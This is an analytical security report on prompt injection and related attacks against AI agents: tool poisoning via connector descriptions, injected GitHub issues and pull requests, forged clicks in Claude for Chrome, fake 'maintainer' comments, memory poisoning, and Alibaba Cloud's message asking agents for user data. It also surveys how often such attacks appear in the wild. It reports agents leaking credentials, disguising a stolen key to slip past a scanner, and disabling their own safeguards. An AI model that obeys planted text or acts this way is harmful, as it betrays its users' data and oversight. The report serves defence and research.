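Outsiders also can't easily check the finders' work, because the old version of an online assistant disappears when the maker updates its servers. With a program that runs on a customer's own computer, other researchers can install the old version and repeat the attack. Reddy and Gujral's separate study of EchoLeak is not an independent test, because they worked from public information and did not reproduce the attack. Their paper has a table showing which defences would have stopped each stage, and it once describes the entries as results of "our tests".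 Elsewhere it calls the table theoretical and says that they ran no experiments, so the entries are best read as informed opinion.

All the companies that found these flaws sell security products. Ravia's report ends by recommending Aim Security's guardrails. It says they could protect all AI agents but gives no test results. On 19 November, AppOmni (2025) announced a product to protect ServiceNow's agents, the same month that the press reported its findings. TechFinitive's *GeminiJack zero-click vulnerability exposes dangerous underbelly of the AI revolution* points out that Noma also offers to secure companies' AI. Selling security products gives these companies a useful incentive to look hard for weaknesses, but also a reason to describe them dramatically. For example, Aim Security says EchoLeak led to the "complete compromise of Copilot data integrity". In computer security, integrity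 means that nobody has improperly altered the data, but EchoLeak disclosed data without altering it.

Ravia reports Microsoft's confirmation that EchoLeak affected no customers, but doesn't say how Microsoft checked. A victim would have had little reason to report anything, since the assistant's reply didn't mention the attacker's email and the data travelled through one of Microsoft's own services. Microsoft could search its server records for signs of an attack, but customers and outside researchers can't see those records.

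## Case reports: coding agents, browsers and tool connectors

An attacker can also reach an agent through the connectors that supply its tools, the code it works on, its settings, its saved memory or the browser it runs in. Most of the reports are about coding agents, which can run commands on a developer's computer, where passwords and keys are often stored.

### What a connector tells the model

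A connector gives the agent a list of the tools it provides. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and the details the model has to fill in. The agent's software puts this list in the context window so the model can choose a tool.

A useful tool description contains instructions. If a calendar tool's description specifies dates with the year first, the model should write them that way. Developers therefore want models to follow tool descriptions, even though a stranger may have written them. Training a model to ignore commands in tool outputs doesn't protect it from a malicious description, because the model receives the description before any tool has run.

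Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes tool poisoning, an attack in which a connector's author hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. The researchers built a tool that appeared to add two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a coding agent. When the user asked for a sum, the agent also read private files, including login details for other services and a key for signing in to other computers. It sent their contents to the connector along with the numbers.

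In another test, the malicious tool didn't have to run for the attack to work. The researchers connected Cursor to a trustworthy email connector and a malicious calculator tool, whose description included false guidance about the email tool. The agent then sent the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. Anyone who checked the history would have seen only calls to the trusted email tool, with the attacker's address in the details.

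Invariant Labs sells security for agents, and its report doesn't say how often the attacks worked. Willison responded to such findings by warning that mixing powerful tools with untrusted input lets attackers make those tools do "whatever they want". That was too strong even then, since a model may ignore a planted instruction. But a poisoned tool description has an advantage over a hostile email, because a model should normally follow tool descriptions.

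### What approval prompts leave out

Cursor required the user's approval before calling the adding tool, but the prompt showed little more than the tool's name. Even the expanded view hid the stolen key, so the user approved what looked like a sum. An approval prompt protects people only if it shows what the agent is about to do, including the data it will send.

Approving a connector at installation has a different weakness, because its owner can change the descriptions later. Invariant Labs recommends that agents stay on an approved version and compare a digital fingerprint of each description with that of the original. This would reliably detect changes, but not a description that was deceptive from the start. The company also recommends showing users the full descriptions, which would help a careful reader with one connector, but someone with ten could have more text than they would ever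 check.

People also extend agents with "skills", which are packages of instructions and sometimes code. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports on an audit of nearly 4,000 skills on the ClawHub marketplace. More than a third had at least one security flaw, and 13.4% had a critical one. A flaw can be accidental, so these figures don't show how many skills were malicious.

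### Text in pull requests and comments

Many programmers store and discuss their code on GitHub. Someone who wants to change a project's code opens a pull request, which has a title, a description and comments. People can also report problems by opening an "issue". On a public project, strangers can usually do both.

GitHub can start a program when someone posts. Some projects use this to run an agent that reviews new code or answers reports. The agent works on a temporary computer, which may hold credentials for the project and for the AI service. A stranger can therefore send text to an agent with access to those credentials, often without anyone on the project doing anything.

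Aonan Guan, a security engineer, tested three such agents with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three makers confirmed the findings.

| Agent | Where the outsider's text entered | What the agent gave away | Maker's response | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
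| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Title of a pull request | Credentials, including its own key | Blocked one tool | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Title and comments of an issue | Its own key | Added warnings to the agent's instructions | $1,337 |
| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Hidden comment in an issue | Credentials | Called it a known architectural limitation | $500 |

The attacks on Anthropic's and Google's agents started automatically, while the attack on Copilot began only after a developer assigned it the issue. The agents leaked the stolen data through GitHub, for example by posting it in a comment. Restricting the agents to trusted web addresses would not have stopped this, because an agent that works on GitHub has to be able to write there.

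According to *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, GitHub by default withholds secrets when a pull request comes from an outsider's copy of the project. Projects that keep this default are therefore less exposed to the attack on Anthropic's agent than the demonstration suggests. But the default applies to pull requests, and the attacks on the other two agents came through issues.

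### Bounties without public warnings

Guan reported the problem to Anthropic in October 2025. The Next Web says Anthropic paid the bounty in November, raised the problem's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and updated the security advice in its documentation. GitHub at first said it could not reproduce the Copilot attack, then paid a bounty in March 2026. Guan published the findings in April.

None of the three companies published a security advisory or gave the weakness a CVE number, which would identify it in the public catalogue that companies use to check their software for known flaws. Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, quotes Guan as knowing "for sure" that some users were "pinned to a vulnerable version". A pinned program stays on one version until someone changes it. Invariant Labs recommends pinning to protect against connectors that change after approval,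 but people who pin depend on public warnings to learn when to update.

The lack of an established way to disclose weaknesses in AI agents, which The Next Web gives as the reason for the silence, explains only part of it. The same article mentions three CVE entries for Anthropic's connector to Git, the version-control software GitHub is based on, so the CVE catalogue can include some weaknesses of this kind. A model's tendency to follow planted text is harder to catalogue, because there may be no version without the problem. The companies could still have warned customers which settings were dangerous.

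Guan also criticised the fixes. Google added warnings but left its agent with the same tools. Anthropic blocked one tool instead of applying least privilege, which would have limited the agent to the tools it needed for a security review. Guan thought the attack would still work in principle against Anthropic's agent, but had not attempted a full attack after the fix.

A later discovery in a related Anthropic product supports the criticism. On 29 April 2026, Microsoft told Anthropic about a weakness in Claude Code's GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent inside a project's automated jobs. Anthropic ran the agent's commands in an isolated environment without the secrets, but the agent's file-reading tool ran outside it. In Microsoft's laboratory test, a planted instruction led the agent to use that tool to obtain a key. The agent also changed the key's appearance, so GitHub's scanner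 for leaked credentials didn't recognise it.

Anthropic fixed the problem within a week by stopping the tool from opening certain sensitive files. Microsoft recommends also applying Meta's Rule of Two, under which such an agent should never have all three of untrusted input, access to secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Withholding secrets from the agent prevents it from leaking them, whichever tool an attacker tries to use.

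The researchers first had a leading AI model search for weaknesses without the source code, and after an hour it had found nothing usable. They found the weakness after giving a model the code and directing its work themselves. An unsuccessful automated test is therefore weak evidence that an agent is secure.

### Repositories and built-in browsers

A coding agent can also encounter hostile material when a developer asks it to work on someone else's code. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN project in which a repository that looked clean exposed a Claude Code user to credential theft and to an attacker taking remote control of their computer. A developer who checks a repository for suspicious files before starting the agent may therefore still miss the danger.

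Some coding tools now include a browser so that the agent can view the website it is building or read documentation. In November 2026, Smith reported weaknesses in the browsers built into Cursor, Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop (*AI Coding Assistants' Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets*). A malicious page could steal credentials, access files on the computer and get an agent to switch off its own safeguards. Browser makers have spent decades keeping web pages away from a computer's files, but a page can bypass that protection through an agent that can use both the browser and the files.

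### Connectors to company systems

Azure DevOps is a Microsoft service that companies use to plan work, store code, and automatically build and release software. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, July 2026) reported that hidden text in the service could make a coding agent access sensitive data with the permissions of the developer using it. The agent in the ServiceNow case also acted with its user's permissions.

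A connector can make those rights very broad. InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026) describes a connector that Microsoft hosts and made generally available in August. It covers planned work, code and build steps, and customers have nothing to install. Claude, ChatGPT and Cursor could not use it at launch because Microsoft's sign-in system lacked features they needed. This incompatibility would end once Microsoft added those features.

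Attacks that make coding agents run an attacker's code can do more harm than those that only read confidential data. Muncaster (2026) reported in June, in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, that Tenet Security had named such attacks "agentjacking". Code running on a developer's computer can generally use whatever that developer's account can use, including systems for which the agent has no connector.

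Database connectors raise the same problem. A company's database may hold customers' support requests alongside tables that no customer should see. If the connector signs in with an account that can read everything, an instruction in a support request could lead the agent to fetch the private tables. Parameterised queries don't prevent this, because the model writes a new, valid query, which the database will run. It is more effective to give the connector an account that can read only the tables the task requires.

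### Instructions that survive the session

Planted text normally disappears when a session ends and the agent's software discards the context. It can last longer if the agent has saved it somewhere that later sessions will read:

- Memory holds notes that an agent keeps about its user or its work. A false note can come back whenever the agent looks up that subject.
- Configuration files hold standing instructions, permissions and the list of connectors, and the agent reads them each time it starts.
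- A shared code repository can pass planted text on to colleagues' agents as well.

A poisoned tool description persists without the agent saving anything, because the connector supplies it again in each new session.

Persistence can also give the model more reason to trust an instruction, because text that arrived in a stranger's email may return as one of the agent's own notes or as part of the user's settings. An investigator who looks only at the session in which the damage happened would find no outside text. Deleting the original email would not help, since the copy in memory would remain.

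Changes to settings can last just as long. If an agent follows a malicious page's advice to disable a safeguard, as in the weaknesses Smith reported, and the tool saves that choice, every later session starts without the safeguard. Opening a project can also be risky. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*, hackers planted malware in Microsoft's repositories that would steal credentials when someone opened the repositories in an AI coding tool.

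The Next Web describes a purchasing agent with authority to approve orders up to $10,000. Attackers allegedly altered its memory to raise the limit to $500,000, and it approved $5 million in fraudulent orders before anyone noticed. The article calls the case documented but names neither the company nor a source, so it is better treated as an illustration. A company could easily avoid this weakness by enforcing the spending limit in the payment software, which can reject an order whatever the agent's memory contains.

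### False facts instead of commands

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it a new task. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) divides the data an agent reads into two kinds. Trusted data comes from the tool itself, such as the sender's address that a mail system attaches to a message. Untrusted data is whatever an outsider can write, such as the message body.

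In this attack, an outsider writes text that imitates the layout of the tool's output. The model then reads part of an email's body as a separate email from someone else, or part of a comment as a separate comment by the project's maintainer. Even a poor imitation can mislead a language model, which lacks the exact rules that ordinary software uses to tell where each record begins and ends.

Choi and colleagues express the difference from ordinary prompt injection in two formulas. Let *I* be the legitimate instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's text. The sign ‖ means that *A* is inside whatever comes before it. In a planted command, the model behaves almost as if *A* were part of its instructions:

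LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* ‖ *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I* ‖ *A*, (*T*, *U*))

In agent data injection, it behaves almost as if *A* were part of the trusted data:

LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* ‖ *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*T* ‖ *A*, *U*))

The attacker adds text to *U* in both cases. The model's mistake is different, so a model that has learned never to follow instructions in untrusted data can still make it.

The attack worked on several real products. When a user asked them to summarise product reviews, Claude for Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source browser agent Nanobrowser clicked the button to buy the product because of a fake review. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI were asked to follow a project maintainer's advice, and they ran an outsider's command because a comment appeared to come from the maintainer. The same three agents also accepted malicious code into a project after reading a false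 record that they had already reviewed it.

OpenAI's Atlas browser resisted the shopping attack. It labels the parts of a page with random codes, so an attacker can't predict which code belongs to which button. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the problems Choi and colleagues reported to them.

The researchers also measured the attack on AgentDojo with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. Without extra defences, 53 of 108 data injections (49.1%) succeeded, compared with about two of the benchmark's 935 planted commands. This gap probably exaggerates how much harder data injection is to resist. Developers had known AgentDojo's commands since 2024, while the data injections were new, and the earlier tests with adaptive attackers showed how much a new attack can raise the success rate. Some data injections also counted as successful because the agent gave a wrong answer, such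 as an incorrect total for a list of payments, which is less serious than running an attacker's program.

A detector made by Meta flagged 326 of the planted commands but none of the data injections, because they contain no suspicious commands. Random labels reduced the attack success rate to 28.7% and hardly affected ordinary work. The strictest form of a system that tracks where each piece of data came from stopped every attack, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

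Approval prompts failed again, for two reasons. Claude for Chrome asked the user to approve a click without saying what it would click or why, which a more detailed prompt would fix. The coding agents showed the command they wanted to run, but wrongly said that the maintainer had recommended it. Their explanation was full and plausible, so the user could detect the attack only by checking the original comment on GitHub.

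The false approval in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's travel refund example raised a similar difficulty, but here the truth can be checked. GitHub records who wrote each comment, so ordinary software could look up the author before an agent acts on the advice. The company would have to decide in advance which facts to check this way.

### Forged clicks in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model read pages and act in accounts where the user is already signed in. Other extensions may run in the same browser, and some have permission to change what happens on Anthropic's website.

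In April 2026, the security company LayerX showed that another extension could use that website to give Claude any instruction. LayerX named the flaw ClaudeBleed. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic issued a fix on 6 May, which LayerX called partial. After the fix, a request from the website could start only nine tasks that Anthropic had written in advance. Three of them read the user's Gmail, a recent document or the calendar.

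Manifold Security then found that the extension started these tasks when it detected a click on the right part of the page, without checking that a person had clicked, so another extension could forge the click. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that the fix had changed which requests were possible without restricting who could make them. The fix was still an improvement, because an attacker who can only choose from nine tasks has much less power than one who can write new instructions.

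By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in this mode and 9.6 for users who had let Claude act without asking. To steal the data, an attacker would also need a way to collect what Claude had read. The extension used in the attack needs permission to run on Anthropic's website, so Constantin (2026) exaggerates the danger in *AI agent security* by writing that any extension a user installs could carry out the attack.

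Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day and closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem. Anthropic released version 1.0.80 on 7 July, and The Hacker News examined it and confirmed that it still had the flaw. There was no fix by 14 July.

A related problem appeared in November. Claude Dispatch let people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on a computer. Weizman reports in *ThisBash Escape* that a browser extension could use Dispatch to run code on any computer signed in to the same Claude account. A malicious extension in an employee's home browser could therefore run code on their work laptop. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman, whose company sells protection against such extensions, argues that other Claude features have the same design.

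### Whether these attacks are prompt injection

The usual definition of prompt injection depends on a model following unintended instructions. The newer attacks fit it badly, as the table shows.

| Attack | Does the attacker's text reach the model? | Whose instructions does the model follow? | Where a fix could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | Yes, in a tool description | The attacker's | Checks on connectors and their versions |
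| Guan's attacks on coding agents | Yes, in a pull request or issue | The attacker's | Limits on the agent's tools and secrets |
| Agent data injection | Yes, in a comment, review or email | The user's, with false facts | Checks against the original records |
| Forged clicks | No | Anthropic's, at a time the attacker chooses | A check that the user really clicked |

Choi and colleagues classify data injection as a new kind of indirect prompt injection. This fits Willison's test, which depends only on whether an application combines trusted and untrusted text. It fits less well with a definition based on instructions, although the boundary isn't sharp. When an attacker posing as a maintainer recommends a command and the agent runs it, the attacker has in effect given an instruction, but the agent follows it only because the user asked it to follow the maintainer's recommendation.

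Manifold also classified the forged clicks as indirect prompt injection, because they make the model act on a prompt that the user didn't choose. They don't meet Willison's test for prompt injection, because the attacker adds no text. The flaw was present whichever Claude model the extension used, and a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still have carried out the task. Hardy's confused deputy describes the case better, because the extension had authority to start a task for its user and used that authority on behalf of another program.

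The label affects what a company buys and tests. A product that scans text for planted commands would not have flagged a forged click, and a benchmark containing only such commands would not have covered the clicks or the false maintainer.

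## Attack attempts and incidents seen in real use

Most of the attacks described so far were demonstrations by security researchers in laboratories or test accounts. To learn what people attempt in real use, several security teams have searched public web pages or live traffic for instructions planted for AI agents. They found many, most of them crude, but there is little public evidence of an agent following such instructions and harming its user.

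### Google's search of the public web

In April 2026 Google reported on a search for indirect prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages each month. The archive covers the English-speaking web, including blogs, forums and their comments, but lacks most social media because it skips sites that require a login or whose owners opt out of copying.

False alarms were the main difficulty. Most pages that contain a typical injection phrase are articles about prompt injection, so Google narrowed its results in three steps:

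1. Software searched for phrases common in known attacks.
2. Gemini, Google's language model, judged the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the page around it.
3. People reviewed what was left.

A March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with a note telling AI agents not to follow the commands quoted in the report. A search for text addressed to AI could easily flag this note as an attack, although its purpose is to protect the reader's agent.

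The planted texts Google found had many purposes. Some were pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. Some site owners wanted summaries of their pages to include extra context, which Google considers benign. Others wanted assistants to recommend their business over competitors, and one of these texts seemed to come from automated marketing software. Some texts tried to keep agents away, including one that sent them to a page that never finishes loading.

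Google classed attempts to steal or destroy data as malicious. It found only a few attempts to steal data, and its example was a site owner's experiment. The destructive texts contained instructions for the assistant to delete all the files on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. Google saw no significant number of attacks using the advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

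Google repeated the search on several monthly copies of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise is hard to interpret. An increase from 25 pages to 33 could easily be chance, unlike one from 2,500 to 3,300. The copies also vary in size, and Google doesn't say whether it corrected for that.

### What other security companies counted

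Unit 42 describes 12 cases from its own monitoring of the web. Across all the planted texts it detected, the most common aim was to make an AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past an AI content moderator (9.5%). Unit 42 gives only percentages, so we can't tell how many texts aimed to destroy data.

Unit 42 concludes that indirect injection is "no longer merely theoretical but is being actively weaponized". Google saw similar texts and thought most came from individuals experimenting or joking. The two assessments differ partly because Unit 42 rates severity by what the author wanted to happen, since it can seldom tell whether a text worked. The texts it rates "critical" include a single hidden line telling an AI to delete its database and a notice at the foot of a personal website that tries to obtain a company's contact data. An agent that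 obeyed could do serious damage, but the rating doesn't reflect how unlikely that is. Many authors also seem to have made little effort, since 37.8% of the texts in Unit 42's own data were in plain view on the page.

Forcepoint, another security company, published ten planted texts from live websites in the same month as Google's report. Their aims included fraud, deleting data and stealing keys. The better models ignore most planted commands in tests, so Sewani goes too far in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* by writing that an agent reading such a page carries out the instructions as legitimate commands. Sewani is more careful in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, explaining that the harm depends on the agent's privileges and that a browser assistant that can only summarise is "low-risk".

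Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of "organized tooling". Forcepoint may be right, but people also copy published examples, and marketing software of the kind Google noticed would put the same text on many sites without any criminal group being involved.

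Check Point, which also sells security products, looked at prompts instead of web pages. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that detections of longer malicious texts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of the prompts it observed, which implies a share of about 0.2% in March. Check Point treats length as an indirect sign of planted text, because attacks inside documents and web pages tend to be longer than those typed into a chat. But the count could also rise if users pasted in more long jailbreaks, if a company generated thousands of malicious prompts to test its own agents, or if the detector improved.

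| Source | What it counted | Result | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Web pages with familiar kinds of planted text | Malicious category up 32% from November 2025 to February 2026 | Changes in the archive, and attacks with unfamiliar wording |
| Unit 42 | Planted texts found in its web monitoring | 14.2% aimed to destroy data | Ratings based on the author's aim |
| Sewani, for Forcepoint | Planted texts on live websites | Ten examples | Selected examples, which can't show how common such texts are |
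| Check Point Research | Long malicious prompts | About five times as many in May 2026 as in March | Pasted jailbreaks, security tests and better detectors |

Google's 32% rise and Check Point's fivefold rise aren't comparable. Both companies may be right that attempts are increasing, but neither figure measures growth in successful attacks. A planted web page has no effect until an agent reads it, and a model may ignore a malicious prompt.

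### Attempts to win money or approval

Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two campaigns discovered by the security company Zscaler. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The attackers pushed both sites up the search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them, and hid the instructions meant for agents from human visitors. Fake documentation is an effective disguise because coding agents often look up documentation on their own and use it as a source of instructions.

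Other attackers try to get a favourable verdict from an AI that reviews content, such as advertisements. In December 2025 Unit 42 found a page selling "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Its creator had labelled the different methods in the code, as someone might in an experiment. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an AI ad reviewer in real use.

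TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way* describes a malicious file from 2025 that contained instructions for AI scanners to classify it as harmless, but the attempt failed. Unit 42 also found a personal website with text addressed to AI recruiters that described its owner as extremely well qualified, much like the CV in the NCSC's example.

A model that does this sort of checking may have no tools beyond a choice between "approve" and "reject", but the attacker wants to influence that choice. If the attack works, the company may publish a scam or interview the wrong person. It loses no data, and neither outcome would show up as a security incident.

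Attackers also look for information that would help with a later attack. Salivio (2026) reports in *Attackers target AI agents with prompt & tool hacks* that, in Check Point's view in January, early attacks on agents concentrated on extracting their internal instructions, bypassing safety controls and exploiting connected tools. An outsider who reads an agent's instructions can learn which tools it has and what it may do with them. In December 2026, a large cloud provider turned out to be asking for the same information.

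### Alibaba Cloud's message to AI agents

Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company that rents out computing power and storage, provides an official command-line tool for managing its services. A developer who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX had been using the tool through an AI agent to look up storage, databases and bills. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that many requests began to fail after about an hour. Some of them returned a message of about 7,000 characters, in English, written for the agent. It asked the agent to send back:

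- the user's login name and the email address attached to their code changes;
- the computer's public internet address and, if it was a rented cloud machine, its provider, region and identifier;
- the agent's name and model;
- the address of the project's code repository;
- the agent's task, instructions, limits and available tools.

The developer's queries required none of this, and the agent would have had to search the computer's settings and configuration files for some of it. *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the message threatened further refusals and promised that a compliant agent could continue making requests.

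The developer did not send the information and tried to find out where the message came from. The evidence pointed to Alibaba's servers rather than a counterfeit tool or someone tampering with the connection. A separate program received the same message over a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba's domain, and the developer's computer had no extra certificate that would have let an intruder rewrite the traffic. The message appeared only when a request included the exact text the official tool uses to identify itself, whether or not it also included an access key. However, the tests came from one person's computer, and another forum user could not reproduce the result.

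On 2 December, Alibaba Cloud's customer service account on Weibo, a Chinese social network, confirmed that the company had sent the message. It said that frequent calls through an AI agent had triggered an anti-abuse measure. According to the company, the questions were meant to help separate suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use, and it would use the answers only for security. It said that in future it would take such measures only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and would no longer send them as prompts. Cornelißen notes that Alibaba has not published a security notice or confirmed that the change is in place.

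There is no sign that any agent complied, and Alibaba hasn't said whether it received any data.

The company blamed the number of requests, but that does not explain why a single request was enough to produce the message. The Hacker News suggests that the earlier hour of heavy use may have left some trace linked to the developer's setup. About 40 minutes before the developer's trouble began, James Kettle, a researcher at the security company PortSwigger, had posted the same text. His AI testing tool had received it from a website in a private bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for flaws. Nobody has confirmed a connection between the two events.

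### What a trusted source guarantees

Whatever Alibaba's motive, its message was meant to make an agent follow instructions its user had not given. The user had authorised the agent to ask Alibaba about cloud services. Alibaba had no authority to read settings on the user's computer, but the agent did, so Alibaba asked the agent. If an agent had complied, it would have been a confused deputy, using its user's authority on behalf of one of its own suppliers.

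A valid certificate shows who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the user wants the agent to follow its instructions. Similarly, installing a tool from its official publisher protects the user from a counterfeit, but the publisher can change what its servers send back without updating the program on the user's computer. Staying on an approved version, as Invariant Labs recommends for connectors, would not have prevented this message from arriving.

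A list of trusted addresses would not have stopped the data from leaving either, because Alibaba's message told the agent to send it to another address on the same Alibaba domain. A company that uses Alibaba Cloud would probably have approved the whole domain.

The case also complicates Choi and colleagues' distinction between a tool's own data and text from outsiders, because the service behind the tool wrote these instructions. It makes more sense to trust a source only on particular subjects. Alibaba is the best authority on how much a customer owes it, but it has no special authority on which of that customer's files an agent should open.

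Alibaba Cloud sells a product that defends against prompt injection, and warns in its advertising that any AI application is exposed if it reads untrusted text and holds sensitive permissions. An ordinary error or a rate limit would have slowed an abusive customer without involving the customer's model.

Agent suppliers can also collect information without misleading a model. In July, The Next Web (2026) reported that Claude Code contained hidden code that looked for signs that a user was in China, such as the computer's time zone. The code passed the result to Anthropic through tiny changes to the text the program sent to the company's servers. Because ordinary code collected and sent the information, neither a well-trained model nor a scanner that checks tool outputs for commands would have prevented it. Users therefore have to trust an agent's supplier even if the agent is protected against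 prompt injection.

### Prompt adware

People sometimes install planted instructions themselves. Haiou is a set of files for jailbreaking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Check Point found that it also changes the instructions Codex follows in every task, so that Codex responds to a common greeting with an advertisement for an AI gateway. An AI gateway is a service that forwards users' requests to language models. Drimel (2026) calls this "prompt adware" in *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk*.

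This case has features of both jailbreaking and injection. The user tries to break the model's rules but also becomes a victim, because the jailbreak's author has added instructions for a different purpose. This can happen without a security flaw in Codex, since an agent is supposed to follow its configuration. Check Point's July report describes planted configuration files as the lasting method that attackers now use to get around the safeguards of commercial models. Haiou also puts its advertisement in a configuration file.

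Check Point didn't see Haiou steal any data and has no evidence that the advertised gateway is malicious. Still, a gateway handles everything its users send to a model. Drimel cites academic research on other gateways, some of which intercepted data, exposed cloud service keys or inserted tool calls.

An advertisement that appears in answer to "hello" is easy to notice. Drimel is more concerned that the same method could quietly steer an agent's technical advice or product choices, as planted text did with the simulated shopping assistants described earlier. An agent would also treat instructions in its configuration as more authoritative than text attached to an offer.

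Haiou's developer had apparently also experimented with Claude Code. In Check Point's test, Claude Code recognised the attempt and refused to follow the added instruction. A subtler instruction, such as one to favour a particular supplier, would be much harder to distinguish from the user's own requests.

### Injection and stolen credentials

Neither Google nor Unit 42 identifies a victim whose agent obeyed one of the texts they found. Many incidents with real victims do involve AI, but usually not an agent obeying a text of this kind.

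In May 2026, a report on Forcepoint's *X-Labs* blog described how a group called TeamPCP had turned LiteLLM into a tool for stealing credentials. Developers use LiteLLM to connect their software to different companies' models. They are attractive targets because they tend to have valuable keys on their computers. But a poisoned developer tool can collect those keys with ordinary code, without involving a model.

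404 Media reported that hackers had planted malware in Microsoft's repositories. This came closer to an attack on agents because it targeted people using AI coding tools. But opening a project can start a program automatically, so a theft by such malware doesn't by itself show that a model followed planted text.

Check Point also mentions a criminal breach of several Mexican government agencies in which the attackers used AI to carry out part of the intrusion.

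After an attack, a company can lock out someone who signed in with a stolen key by cancelling the key. A hijacked agent uses its own access, often from its usual computer and during legitimate work. Giving it a new key would not help, because it could make the same mistake the next time it read the same text.

An injection can also lead to credential theft. In Guan's tests on GitHub, planted text led coding agents to give away keys, which an attacker could then have used without the agent. An investigator would later see only a stranger using a valid key, and might record the case as ordinary credential theft unless the company had kept a record of what the agent read. Statistics for stolen passwords and keys may therefore include some injections, though nobody knows how many.

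Cornelißen cites one case in which a model obeyed an injected command. The model was part of ARTEX, a framework that tests computer systems by attacking them, and it carried out the command even though ARTEX explicitly marked tool outputs as untrusted. Such tools are unusually exposed because they have to read whatever their targets send back. Kettle's testing tool was exposed in the same way when a target sent it the text that later appeared at Alibaba.

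### How exposed companies' agents are

Even with a reliable count of attacks, a company could not judge how much danger it is in without also knowing how many agents it runs, what they read and what they can do.

Check Point found that organisations used an average of ten AI applications a month, many without official approval. It also reports that the share of prompts carrying a high risk of exposing sensitive data rose from 2% to 4% in a year, and was 5.91% in business services. Those percentages mostly concern data that employees may expose without an attacker being involved, for example by pasting a contract into a chatbot. A mail agent can be open to attack by outsiders even if no employee ever types anything sensitive. The finding about unapproved applications is more relevant to attacks on agents, because a security team can't restrict an agent it doesn't know about.

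The audit of skills on ClawHub is similarly limited, because companies might have installed very few of the flawed skills, or mainly the worst ones.

A sound survey of how exposed agents are to attack would start with a random sample of agents in use. For each agent, researchers would record which of its sources outsiders can write to, what private data it can reach, and which actions it can take without asking for approval. They would then test the agent as the company had set it up. Product documentation isn't enough, because two customers with the same ServiceNow software could face very different risks depending on their settings.

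A simple formula shows how such a survey would fit with the other evidence. Suppose an agent reads *N* items from outside, a share *f* of them contain an attack, and the agent obeys an attack with probability *p*. The expected number of successful attacks is

*E* = *N* × *f* × *p*

If *f* were 1%, about the share Check Point observed in May, and *p* were 0.5%, the rate for the most robust model in Gray Swan's contest, one attack would succeed for every 20,000 items. At Check Point's share for March, one would succeed for every 100,000.

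This is an illustration, not a forecast, because Check Point's figure covers prompts of many kinds and the contest's conditions favoured the attackers. A company can count *N* itself and estimate *p* by testing, but *f* is much harder to find because the company has to recognise attacks to count them. An average would also mislead a company that a skilled attacker had singled out.

### What the counts leave out

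Google's results are good evidence that crude injection attempts are common on the web, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare. Its search began with familiar injection phrases, so it was bound to find crude, well-known attacks, and Google acknowledges that it may have missed others. Such a search would probably miss EchoLeak's planted email, which read like normal office correspondence, and the false reviews and comments that Choi and colleagues used, which contained no suspicious commands.

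An archive also misses instructions that a page assembles only after it has loaded in a browser, and Unit 42 found pages that do this. It could miss a page that an attacker puts up for a few days and takes down before the next monthly copy.

A search may find planted text without revealing who put it there. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that site owners, contributors and adversaries can all place instructions in web content. The same sentence might be a site owner's joke on one page and a stranger's attack in the comments on another.

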